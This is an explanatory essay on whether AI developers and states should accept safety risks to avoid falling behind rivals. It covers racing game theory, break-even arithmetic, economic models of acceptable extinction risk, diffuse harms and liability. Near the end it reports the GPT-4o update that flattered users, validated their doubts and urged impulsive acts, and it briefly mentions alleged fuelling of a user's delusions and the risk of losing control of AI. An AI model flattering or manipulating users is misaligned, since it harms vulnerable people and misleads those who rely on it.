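# Competitive-disadvantage arguments for accepting AI safety risks in deployment

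## The argument and the claims it rests on

A competitive-disadvantage argument is the claim that a company or state should accept a safety risk from artificial intelligence because avoiding it would let a rival get ahead. Companies use the argument when deciding how long to test a new model before selling it, and governments use it when deciding whether to regulate those companies. The risks range from scams and bad medical advice to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, people losing control of systems more capable than they are.

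Most of the companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others. There are few of them because developing such models is expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) put the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and found that such costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

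Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether through public release or by having the developer's own staff work with it, sometimes months before customers can. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones, as Bengio and colleagues note, and use them partly to help build the next model. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, OpenAI says that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Armed forces deploy models too. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* mentions a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 that calls for fielding new models within 30 days. A restriction on one kind of use can leave the others unrestricted, so a company that keeps a model off the market may still use it internally every day.

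### The four premises

The argument concerns safeguards, meaning any test, delay, restriction or protection that lowers the risk from an AI system and costs time, money or capability. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Rivals will go on regardless of whether this company or state keeps the safeguard.
2. The safeguard costs position. It shortens the lead over those behind, or lengthens the gap to those in front.
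3. Losing position is a grave loss, whether of revenue, influence, military power or security.
4. The added risk is modest. "Added" means compared with what would have happened otherwise; company policies call this marginal risk.

To get from these claims to a decision, the argument also needs to compare two quantities. The first is the strategic loss multiplied by the probability that the safeguard would cause it. The second is the harm multiplied by how much omitting the safeguard raises its probability. If the first is larger, the conclusion is that the risk should be accepted.

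Much of the argument's force comes from the way its premises support each other. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model next month, the public will face most of the danger anyway, and a cautious developer will have delayed it by about a month. The claim that rivals will go on regardless therefore makes the added risk look smaller. It also makes falling behind look worse, because somebody less careful may take the vacant place. A person can believe all this and still care a good deal about safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the obvious example. He holds that a company with good safety practices can shame or tempt others into copying them, and that it can do this more effectively when it is ahead. He concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

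Without the word "modest", weighing the risk against the loss from falling behind could justify accepting large risks if that loss were large enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find lagging behind a rival unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. An official who did so would be making a different and much bolder argument than one who accepted a slightly higher rate of fraud.

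### Companies against companies, states against states

In the company version of the argument, the rivals are other firms, and a developer that falls behind them loses customers, investors and researchers. In the prospectus it filed before its stock market listing in 2026, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. A prospectus lists dangers to the business, so the warning supports only the premise that safeguards weaken a company's competitive position. Some developers have gone further. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions in their safety policies that let them lower their protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

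In the state version of the argument, the rival is a foreign power, nearly always China for American speakers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts".

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the state version of the argument in order to attack it. They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. On their reading, people who want their country to race toward AGI assume that it is feasible soon and that some other state is racing or will. They also assume that sole control of AGI would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate everyone else, and that a nation's security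 and prosperity depend on who gets it. This is the premise of a grave loss in its most extreme form, because a dominated country cannot catch up later. Without a decisive advantage, they point out, there is no finishing line, just as there is no level of GDP that countries race to reach. Coming second would still be a disadvantage, but a much less frightening one.

They also acknowledge three supporting arguments for racing. AGI that does what its makers intend could cure diseases and raise incomes, so delaying it could also harm people. Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as intended, may depend on having advanced systems to study and to use as assistants, in which case slowing the development of those systems would also slow safety work. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a small lead could turn into a large one.

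Some arguments combine the two versions. Companies invoke China when they argue against domestic rules, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's case against certain copyright regulations as an example. In an essay that mainly calls for the industry to slow down, Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and gives this as one reason why stopping AI development would be undesirable. Combining the versions can mislead, because Congress can bind every American developer with one statute, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China. The claim that rivals will continue regardless may therefore be true of one pair of competitors but not another, and evidence about China does not show what an American company would do.

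### Why each takes a risk that all would rather avoid

Suppose that everyone involved would prefer a slower and safer contest. Three ideas from economics help explain why they may not get one.

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those whose decisions cause it. When someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a real person, the victim bears the distress and social damage, and the harm costs the developer little. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in safety most where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, since nobody then makes the developer pay for them.

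A shared risk is a danger that would harm every competitor and bystander, whoever caused it. A developer therefore has reason to be careful, but its own care gives it little protection. In a model of firms racing to AGI by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, a firm may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

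Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Two firms face a disaster that would cost each of them 100. Its probability is 30 percent if both race, 25 percent if only one does, and zero if neither does. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 20, and two racing firms are equally likely to win. If a firm's rival is racing and it races too, it can expect to lose 30 from the disaster and gain 7 from the prize, a net loss of 23. If it drops out, it can expect to lose 25. Both firms therefore keep racing, although neither would lose anything if neither had started.

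This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing view as the best-known case, the prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Racing is then the better choice even if the premise that rivals will go on regardless is false. In the invented example above, a firm that raced alone would expect −10, so it would stay out if it trusted its rival to stay out. Its decision therefore depends entirely on whether that premise is true.

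A race can also reduce safety even when outsiders face no harm. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, argued in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum that a competitor can rationally accept more danger to itself alone to keep up, and that externalities make this worse. The incentive is strongest when rivals are close, and it weakens when one is so far ahead or behind that extra effort makes no difference. The outcome is wasteful because position is relative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that if one developer cuts its testing and the rest follow, they all invest less in safety than they would like and end up roughly where they started.

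This shows why unilateral restraint, keeping a safeguard whether or not rivals do, is a different proposal from a common rule that binds all developers at once. A developer may sincerely ask for a common rule while refusing to restrain itself unilaterally. This does not show that competition always lowers safety, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that the effect needs evidence in each setting.

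### Three kinds of restraint

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) summed up the industry's dilemma as a choice between slowing down and risking falling behind, or pressing ahead and risking losing control. In this debate, "slowing down" can mean at least three different things, some of which would set a lab back more than others.

The mildest precaution is to test a model and add protections before release. The developer loses some weeks of sales and some staff time, and the model may become less useful if the protections also block harmless requests. Work on the next model need not be delayed, because other teams can continue it during testing. The main risk to the developer is that a less cautious competitor may reach customers first.

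Holding back a finished model stretches that exposure over months. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei later cited the four months in defence of the company's record. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That lead depends partly on what rivals have on sale. A developer that holds back a model can still study it and use it for research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that developers behind the leaders learn from released models, for instance by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can't copy a model that nobody outside the company can use. If copying is worth about six months of progress to Chinese developers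 and American developers hold their models for six months longer, the real gap in capability may hardly change, even though American revenue falls.

Slowing development, by contrast, delays the capability itself. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this substantial in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only about 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. The same delay can therefore be a serious disadvantage in the company version of the argument and a fairly small one in the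 state version. It also doesn't immediately reduce revenue, since existing products go on selling. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

How far a developer falls behind by slowing down depends on what it slows. ChinaTalk argues that a developer that gives up a large share of its computers falls behind less than one might guess, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before. A month's pause now gives competitors about a month, but 80,000 Hours reasons that if a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, that month might be worth several, and the gap would keep growing while the pause lasted.

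That is why limiting internal use of a model, even a finished one, belongs with slowing development. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The statistician Olle Häggström thinks the promise almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A company gives up different things when it delays this research for two weeks than when it delays sales for two weeks, so an estimate of the loss from one is little help in estimating the loss from the other.

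### Logic, facts and consistency

Someone who encounters the argument in practice can ask three questions, which can have different answers: whether it is valid, whether its premises are true in that case, and whether the person making it applies it consistently.

The argument is valid if "accept the risk" follows from its premises, including the premise that the strategic loss outweighs the added harm. Whether it follows depends largely on which options are compared when weighing the loss against the harm. If the only options are to drop a safeguard or to be the only developer that keeps it, the comparison leaves out less burdensome safeguards and a rule that applies to all developers.

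Whether the premises are true is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the competitor, the safeguard and the timing. Evidence that a six-week training delay weakens a developer's competitive position does not show that a week of testing would. Advocates of caution need to be equally specific. If they blame a release for harm that a competitor's model would have caused anyway, they misjudge the added risk, just as a developer does when it ignores the harm.

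People who use the argument should be consistent about how large a lead they need. An official who says that a six-month lead is too short for caution should be able to name one that would be long enough. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. When Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should first get further ahead and would then be more comfortable with slowing. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and she recalls in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from the policies on offer that the real answer was "the larger, the better".

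## Weighing an added risk against a lost lead

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to skip a safeguard, such as six weeks of extra testing on a new model. There might be a catastrophe, which would cost C, and the developer might lose its lead, which would cost L. If it keeps the safeguard, the catastrophe has probability p and the loss of the lead has probability q. The expected loss, meaning each loss multiplied by its probability and then added up, is pC + qL. Skipping the safeguard raises the probability of catastrophe by a and lowers the probability of losing the lead by b, so the expected loss becomes (p + a)C + (q − b)L. Skipping pays only if this new sum is smaller. Since pC and qL appear in both sums, they cancel, which leaves the break-even test:

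a × C < b × L

The left side is the expected harm that skipping adds, and the right side is the expected strategic loss that it avoids.

If skipping the tests adds 1 percentage point to the probability of catastrophe and takes 5 points off the probability of losing the lead, the argument for skipping them holds only if losing the lead is more than one fifth as bad as the catastrophe. In general, this threshold is the increase in the probability of catastrophe divided by the decrease in the probability of losing the lead.

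How hard that is depends on the catastrophe. If it is a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, losing the lead need only cost more than $20 billion. If it is human extinction, anyone who skips the tests must dread losing the lead so much that they would take a one-in-five chance of extinction to avoid it. And if nothing could be worse than the catastrophe, skipping is never right when it adds more points of catastrophe than it saves points of losing the lead. (C can also stand for many small harms to users, although adding those up raises problems of its own.)

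Because p cancels, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is overall can still agree about a particular safeguard if they agree about what it changes.

### Changing the assumptions one at a time

The calculation so far counts everyone's losses. A company that bears only 1 percent of the catastrophe compares a × 0.01C with b × L, so it gains by taking the risk if L is more than one five-hundredth of C, rather than one fifth. Even 1 percent may be too high, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's estimate that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would bear at most one six-hundredth of that. If skipping the tests still adds 1 point to the risk of catastrophe and takes 5 points off the risk of losing the lead, the company would gain by skipping them if losing its lead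 would cost it more than $200 billion. Society would gain only if losing the lead would cost more than $120 trillion.

Society may also lose much less than the company does when a competitor takes the lead. If customers move from one American developer to another, one set of shareholders gains much of what the other loses, and the customers may be no worse off. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore overestimate the harm of losing the lead, as well as underestimating the harm of a catastrophe. It overestimates the harm of losing the lead by less if the new leader is a hostile state, because that state's gains don't offset anyone else's losses.

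In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before each of three competing labs would accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. If the labs decided together, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percent, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A lab deciding alone would demand 8.3 percent, 33 times as much. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because the lab counts only its own third of the hazard, and 7.5 because a month's head start improves its odds of winning a prize that some lab will win anyway. The 8.3 percent figure is illustrative, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that his labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research, and he assumed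 a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed. The 0.25 percent figure also leaves out losses to people who don't own a lab. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, conclude that firms would find it easier to sustain a slower pace if they counted any of those wider losses.

Executives would die in an extinction too, but that isn't enough to make them as cautious as would be best for humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

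The risk can also accumulate, because a frontier developer faces the same choice with every model. If it takes a 1 percent risk of catastrophe 20 times and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. But if the 1 percent reflects uncertainty about a single fact, such as whether models of this kind ever turn against their operators, 20 releases may carry little more risk than one.

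Repeating the decision can raise the bar, even though skipping the safeguard helps protect the lead each time. Suppose the developer has a 10 percent chance of losing its lead with each model if it keeps the safeguard and a 5 percent chance if it skips it. Suppose also that it can never regain a lost lead and that only being ahead at the end counts. After 20 models, it has a 36 percent chance of still being ahead if it always skips the safeguard, compared with 12 percent if it always keeps it. Always skipping therefore adds 18 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and 24 points to the chance of keeping the lead, which raises the bar from one fifth to about three quarters.

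A lead is also worth having only if no catastrophe follows. If the chance of catastrophe is already 50 percent, protecting the lead helps in only about half of the possible futures, and the bar rises from one fifth towards two fifths. At an overall risk of 5 percent, the correction is trivial. So p doesn't quite cancel, and people who think disaster is likely have less reason to value being ahead, unless being ahead helps to prevent it.

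None of these inputs is known with any precision. Suppose the added risk could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3 points and the protection of the lead anywhere from 1.5 to 15. The bar could then be as low as one fiftieth or as high as two, and both sides could defend their conclusion with reasonable numbers. The test still works with uncertain inputs, but it needs their averages, which may differ from people's best guesses. If the added risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 points, the middle value is 1 but the average is 3.7. The average strategic gain can exceed the best guess in the same way, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour caution. Uncertainty does favour safeguards that measure the risk, because they might reveal a 10-point danger and change the decision.

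A rival's less safe system may also cause the same catastrophe. Suppose a rival in the lead would be 10 percentage points more likely to cause it than this developer would. Keeping the safeguard makes it 5 points more likely that the rival leads, which adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points to the risk of catastrophe. The net added risk from skipping the safeguard is then only half a point, and the bar falls to one tenth. If the rival were 20 points more likely to cause the catastrophe, skipping the safeguard would be as safe as keeping it.

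This is the best reason a safety-minded developer can have for hurrying, but it requires a large difference in risk between the two developers. A 20-point difference is impossible if the rival's systems carry a total risk of only 5 percent. Going first must also prevent the rival's system from doing harm. If the rival finishes its system anyway a few months later, the world faces both risks, and in Gan's model the hazards from different labs add up. Developers may also be tempted to think their rivals careless. If two developers each believe that the other is 20 points more dangerous, both will skip the safeguard, though at most one of them is right.

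### How much risk faster growth is worth

The test needs a way to compare a catastrophe with a benefit. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones offers one by asking how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for much faster growth. In an earlier working paper, Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI raises consumption growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year it runs, and that a single planner chooses how long to run it.

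Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a loss equal to 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. It also raises consumption by 10 percent, so the planner continues. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them relative to consumption, and the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

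How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches 33 percent. Economists often assume more aversion to risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, wellbeing levels off towards a ceiling as consumption grows, and the planner stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. With a coefficient of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at 2 percent. These results assume an extinction risk of 1 percent for each year the AI runs. If the annual risk is 2 percent, another year costs the equivalent of 12 percent of a year's consumption, and the planner should never start in any of these cases. Jones says that he made up both annual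 figures.

In a second version, the world runs the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. The alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. These are the highest risks that the planner should accept:

| Aversion to risk | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
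| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The more cautious planners would accept only slightly more risk for infinite riches than for 10 percent growth, because wealth can raise their wellbeing only up to a limit. Longer life makes a much bigger difference to the risk they would accept. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Jones notes that this gain is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

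The model has no rivals, only a planner who decides for the whole world, so if the planner says no, nobody builds the AI. Jones also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in his code, reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

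Jones's 4.9 percent is the most extinction risk worth accepting to have the technology at all, so it doesn't justify skipping a test, which only brings the technology forward a little. Jones doesn't calculate how much risk is worth accepting to avoid a delay, but his equations imply an answer. If a safeguard's only drawback is that 10 percent growth starts six months later, the almost logarithmic planner should accept about 0.35 percentage points of extinction risk to avoid the delay. With a coefficient of 2, this falls to 0.1 points, and with 3, to 0.06. A safeguard that takes six months is worth keeping if it removes more risk than this, unless it also causes a strategic loss, which the model can't measure.

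In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. He values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, which implies $10 million a life. Posner's $600 trillion, divided among about 8 billion people, is roughly $75,000 each. Anyone who puts a dollar figure on C has to choose between estimates that differ more than a hundredfold.

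### How long it is worth waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts far higher risks than Jones's cautious planners, mainly because he expects much longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only people already alive and compares superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise that average to 1,400 by keeping them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If launching it immediately kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

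Those figures compare launching now with never launching. The results are less startling when Bostrom allows for waiting. Each year of delay, about 2.5 percent of the people who might have been saved die of other causes, while safety work lowers the risk of the launch. His equations imply that another year is worthwhile if it removes more than about 2 percentage points of risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 percent and more than nine years for an initial risk of 50 percent. At 5 percent, waiting isn't worthwhile unless safety work goes considerably faster.

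Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and pausing before full deployment, often for a few months to a little over a year. He also examines tests, which can shorten the wait as well as lengthen it, because the decision-maker can launch early if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with AGI five years away, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait by about two years and raises the risk slightly. Testing improves the expected result in both scenarios.

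In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position of Bostrom's paper accelerationism and says he finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The obvious objection is that the paper gives no weight to future generations, as Bostrom acknowledges. But including them wouldn't necessarily lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gave the future more weight, his cautious planners accepted less risk if AI brought only riches. If it also brought infinite consumption and halved the death rate, they accepted a risk of more than 90 percent, because future people would live longer too.

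Bostrom also leaves rivals out of his equations, though he does discuss them. He notes that nobody fully controls the timing and that a pause may push the work towards less scrupulous developers. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, since this kind of pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A lead of a few months might be long enough for a 3.6-month pause, which is the best choice in many of his scenarios, but the 1.3-year pause that is best in many others would require competitors to stop too.

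Jones, Bostrom and Gan ask different questions, but each of their models implies how much a month of delay must lower the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. Gan states his figures directly, and the others follow from Jones's and Bostrom's equations.

| Who decides | What a month of delay costs them | Reduction in risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's planner (aversion to risk from 3 down to 1.01) | Faster growth starts later | 0.01 to 0.06 points |
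| Bostrom's decision-maker | Some people die who might have been saved | About 0.2 points |
| Gan's three labs together | Profits arrive later | 0.25 points |
| One of Gan's labs alone | Profits arrive later and a rival may win the prize | 8.3 points |

The models' assumptions differ too much for small gaps between their results to mean anything. But even Bostrom, who makes the strongest case for hurrying, would wait a month for a reduction in risk that a lab racing for a prize would dismiss. None of the models accounts for the loss to a country that falls behind a hostile power, and a government's case for accepting the risk has to rest largely on that loss.

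### When accepting the risk is correct

Skipping a safeguard is sometimes right even for someone who counts harm to everyone. Suppose two more weeks of testing would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. The delay would also make it 2 points more likely that a careless rival takes the lead, and the rival's system is 5 points more likely to cause the same catastrophe. Waiting would then add 0.1 points of risk through the rival and remove only 0.01, so insisting on the tests would increase the total risk. If the tests removed a full point instead, skipping them would add 0.9 points on balance. To justify that, losing the lead would have to be nearly half as bad as the catastrophe, apart from this risk.

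Skipping the safeguard is worth the risk only if doing so protects the lead. If rivals respond by dropping the same safeguard, b shrinks towards zero while the danger remains, and no strategic loss is then large enough to justify the risk. The rivals' response is an input to the break-even test, and game models are meant to predict it.

Losing the lead must also harm the people who would bear the risk. A company can meet this condition if its main rival is less careful or works for a hostile government, but not by citing its own revenue. The added risk must also include the risk from later decisions that the same reasoning would permit. A developer that would skip the tests for every new model should weigh a risk closer to 18 percent than to 1 percent.

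There must also be no less risky way to protect the lead. If one week of testing would remove most of the risk that six weeks would, the developer should compare skipping the tests with testing for one week. If work on the next model continues during the tests, b may be small anyway.

The comparison between the added risk and the lost lead should give the same answer across the plausible range of inputs, or at least hold for their averages. That range is so wide that decision-makers could too easily choose inputs that give the answer they want. To guard against this, they should set a limit on the added risk before they see the estimate, as the physicist Arthur Compton did for the first atomic test.

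## Counting harms spread over many people

The break-even test needs a figure for the harm that skipping a safeguard would add. When that harm is spread over many people, each of them may reasonably accept a small risk even though the total harm is enormous. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, and a weakness in it gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm every year. About 12,000 people would then be harmed each year. If the harm is death, and a life is worth the $10 million that Jones's figures imply, the annual loss is $120 billion, or $100 per user. A user who gets several hundred dollars of value from the chatbot each year might sensibly accept the risk. It would be fair to call that user's risk "modest", but misleading to describe the developer's decision that way when it is expected to cause 12,000 deaths a year.

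Harm can also be diffuse because it probably won't happen at all. If the same chatbot instead carried a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of one disaster that seriously harmed all 1.2 billion users, the expected number of victims would again be 12,000 a year, and the break-even test would give the same answer. When each user's risk is independent of the others', there will be close to 12,000 victims every year, and a regulator who looks for them can find them. With the single disaster, there will almost certainly be none in a given year. A developer has a 99.99 percent chance of getting through ten years without it, and would still have a 99.9 percent chance if the danger were ten times greater, so a clean record is almost no evidence that such a risk is small.

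### Whether tiny effects count

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people who dismiss small risks and effects often make an arithmetic mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a very small chance matters when it applies to many people, or when someone takes it many times, because the large number roughly cancels out the small one.

Parfit took the same view of effects too small to feel. In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a dial a thousand notches, from no pain to agony. They then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's dial one notch. The victims end up in the same agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. If unnoticeable effects don't count, none of the torturers has done anything wrong. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that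 together harm people.

The torturers' excuse is little help to a company releasing a chatbot. One decision reaches all 1.2 billion users, so the company alone accounts for all 12,000 victims, each of whom is seriously harmed. The excuse is more tempting when an injury builds up from several sources. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists damage to users' critical thinking among the harms alleged in eight lawsuits that American states filed against OpenAI in October 2026. If several companies' chatbots each weaken critical thinking slightly, perhaps none of them makes a noticeable difference.

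The main reply to Parfit is that some contributions make no difference at all. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), considered a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know which purchase will trigger the order should therefore expect to cause one chicken's death on average, the same as if every purchase caused one death. Mark Budolfson objected that real supply chains contain waste and slack, so the chance of triggering an order may be much lower than one in 25. Julia Nefsky objected that in cases like the torturers' there may be no point at which one more contribution makes the pain worse, so no contribution would have a chance of triggering the harm.

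Both objections have some force, but neither lets a developer infer that its contribution is harmless merely because it is small. If banks' fraud checks would catch all the extra scams that a weaker filter lets through, the developer can point to that slack. If every weakening produces more victims, the average is a fair guide. (The claim that restraint is useless because rivals will cause the harm anyway is a separate argument, which depends on what rivals do.)

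T. M. Scanlon doubted that small harms should be added up at all. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagined a technician trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a football match, and Scanlon would do so however many millions are watching. This is a good reason not to let a billion minor annoyances outweigh a death, but it doesn't make the harm to the 12,000 count for less, because each of them suffers something serious. It also counts against a developer that would offset their injuries with small conveniences for everybody else. The developer could answer that, beforehand, every user faced only a tiny risk and stood to gain overall. That answer works best when the risk is spread evenly over the people who benefit, and it is weak when most of the risk falls on children or on people who are already ill.

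### Why a developer undercounts them

A company can usually trace a strategic loss to a specific rival's model release and see within weeks how many customers have left, but nobody can name the 12,000 in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that strangers will send money to save one little girl who needs an operation, but few will care that hospitals may decline and slightly more people may die if a tax lapses.

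Many of the victims remain hard to identify even afterwards. A mental illness may take months to develop, by which time the company may have replaced the model, and people also fall ill without using chatbots. Bengio and colleagues found ample documentation that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. An executive who has a sales forecast but no estimate of the harm can easily treat the harm as zero. Bengio and colleagues call the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed.

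The outcome is a market failure, in which buyers and sellers each act sensibly but together produce too little safety. Bengio and colleagues expect the shortfall to be worst for harms like these, and invented numbers can illustrate how large it could be. If one in 100 of the 12,000 victims can prove what caused the harm, and each wins $5 million, the developer pays $600 million a year. The harm, valued at $10 million per victim, is $120 billion a year. The developer therefore has a financial reason to spend at most $600 million on a safeguard that could be worth 200 times as much to the public. Customers won't make up the difference by choosing a safer product, because they can't tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from a risk of 2 in 100,000. Regulation could make up the difference, but Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management is still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have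 started to make some practices legal duties.

Courts are still working out which rules determine how much developers have to pay. OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT. The company argues that chatbot conversations are protected speech, that it had no duty to warn the police and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). In three suits over a shooting at Florida State University, it also denied that ChatGPT is a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). If judges agree that it isn't one, victims will be unable to use product-liability law, which often doesn't require them to prove that the maker was careless.

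The people who would be harmed also have no say in the launch, and some aren't customers. State attorneys general can represent them to some extent by suing on the public's behalf, but they usually act after the release.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in May 2024. Some people now suing the company say that fear of a rival shaped the launch. One suit comes from the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself. As Fortune (2025) reported, the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. The estate also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day ahead of Google. If the allegation is true, OpenAI gave up most of the planned testing to launch a day before Google rather than weeks or months after.

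OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with a later update to the model, in April 2025. The company had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made other changes at the same time. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

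OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it, so the company had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval. It released the new version and later said that this was the wrong call.

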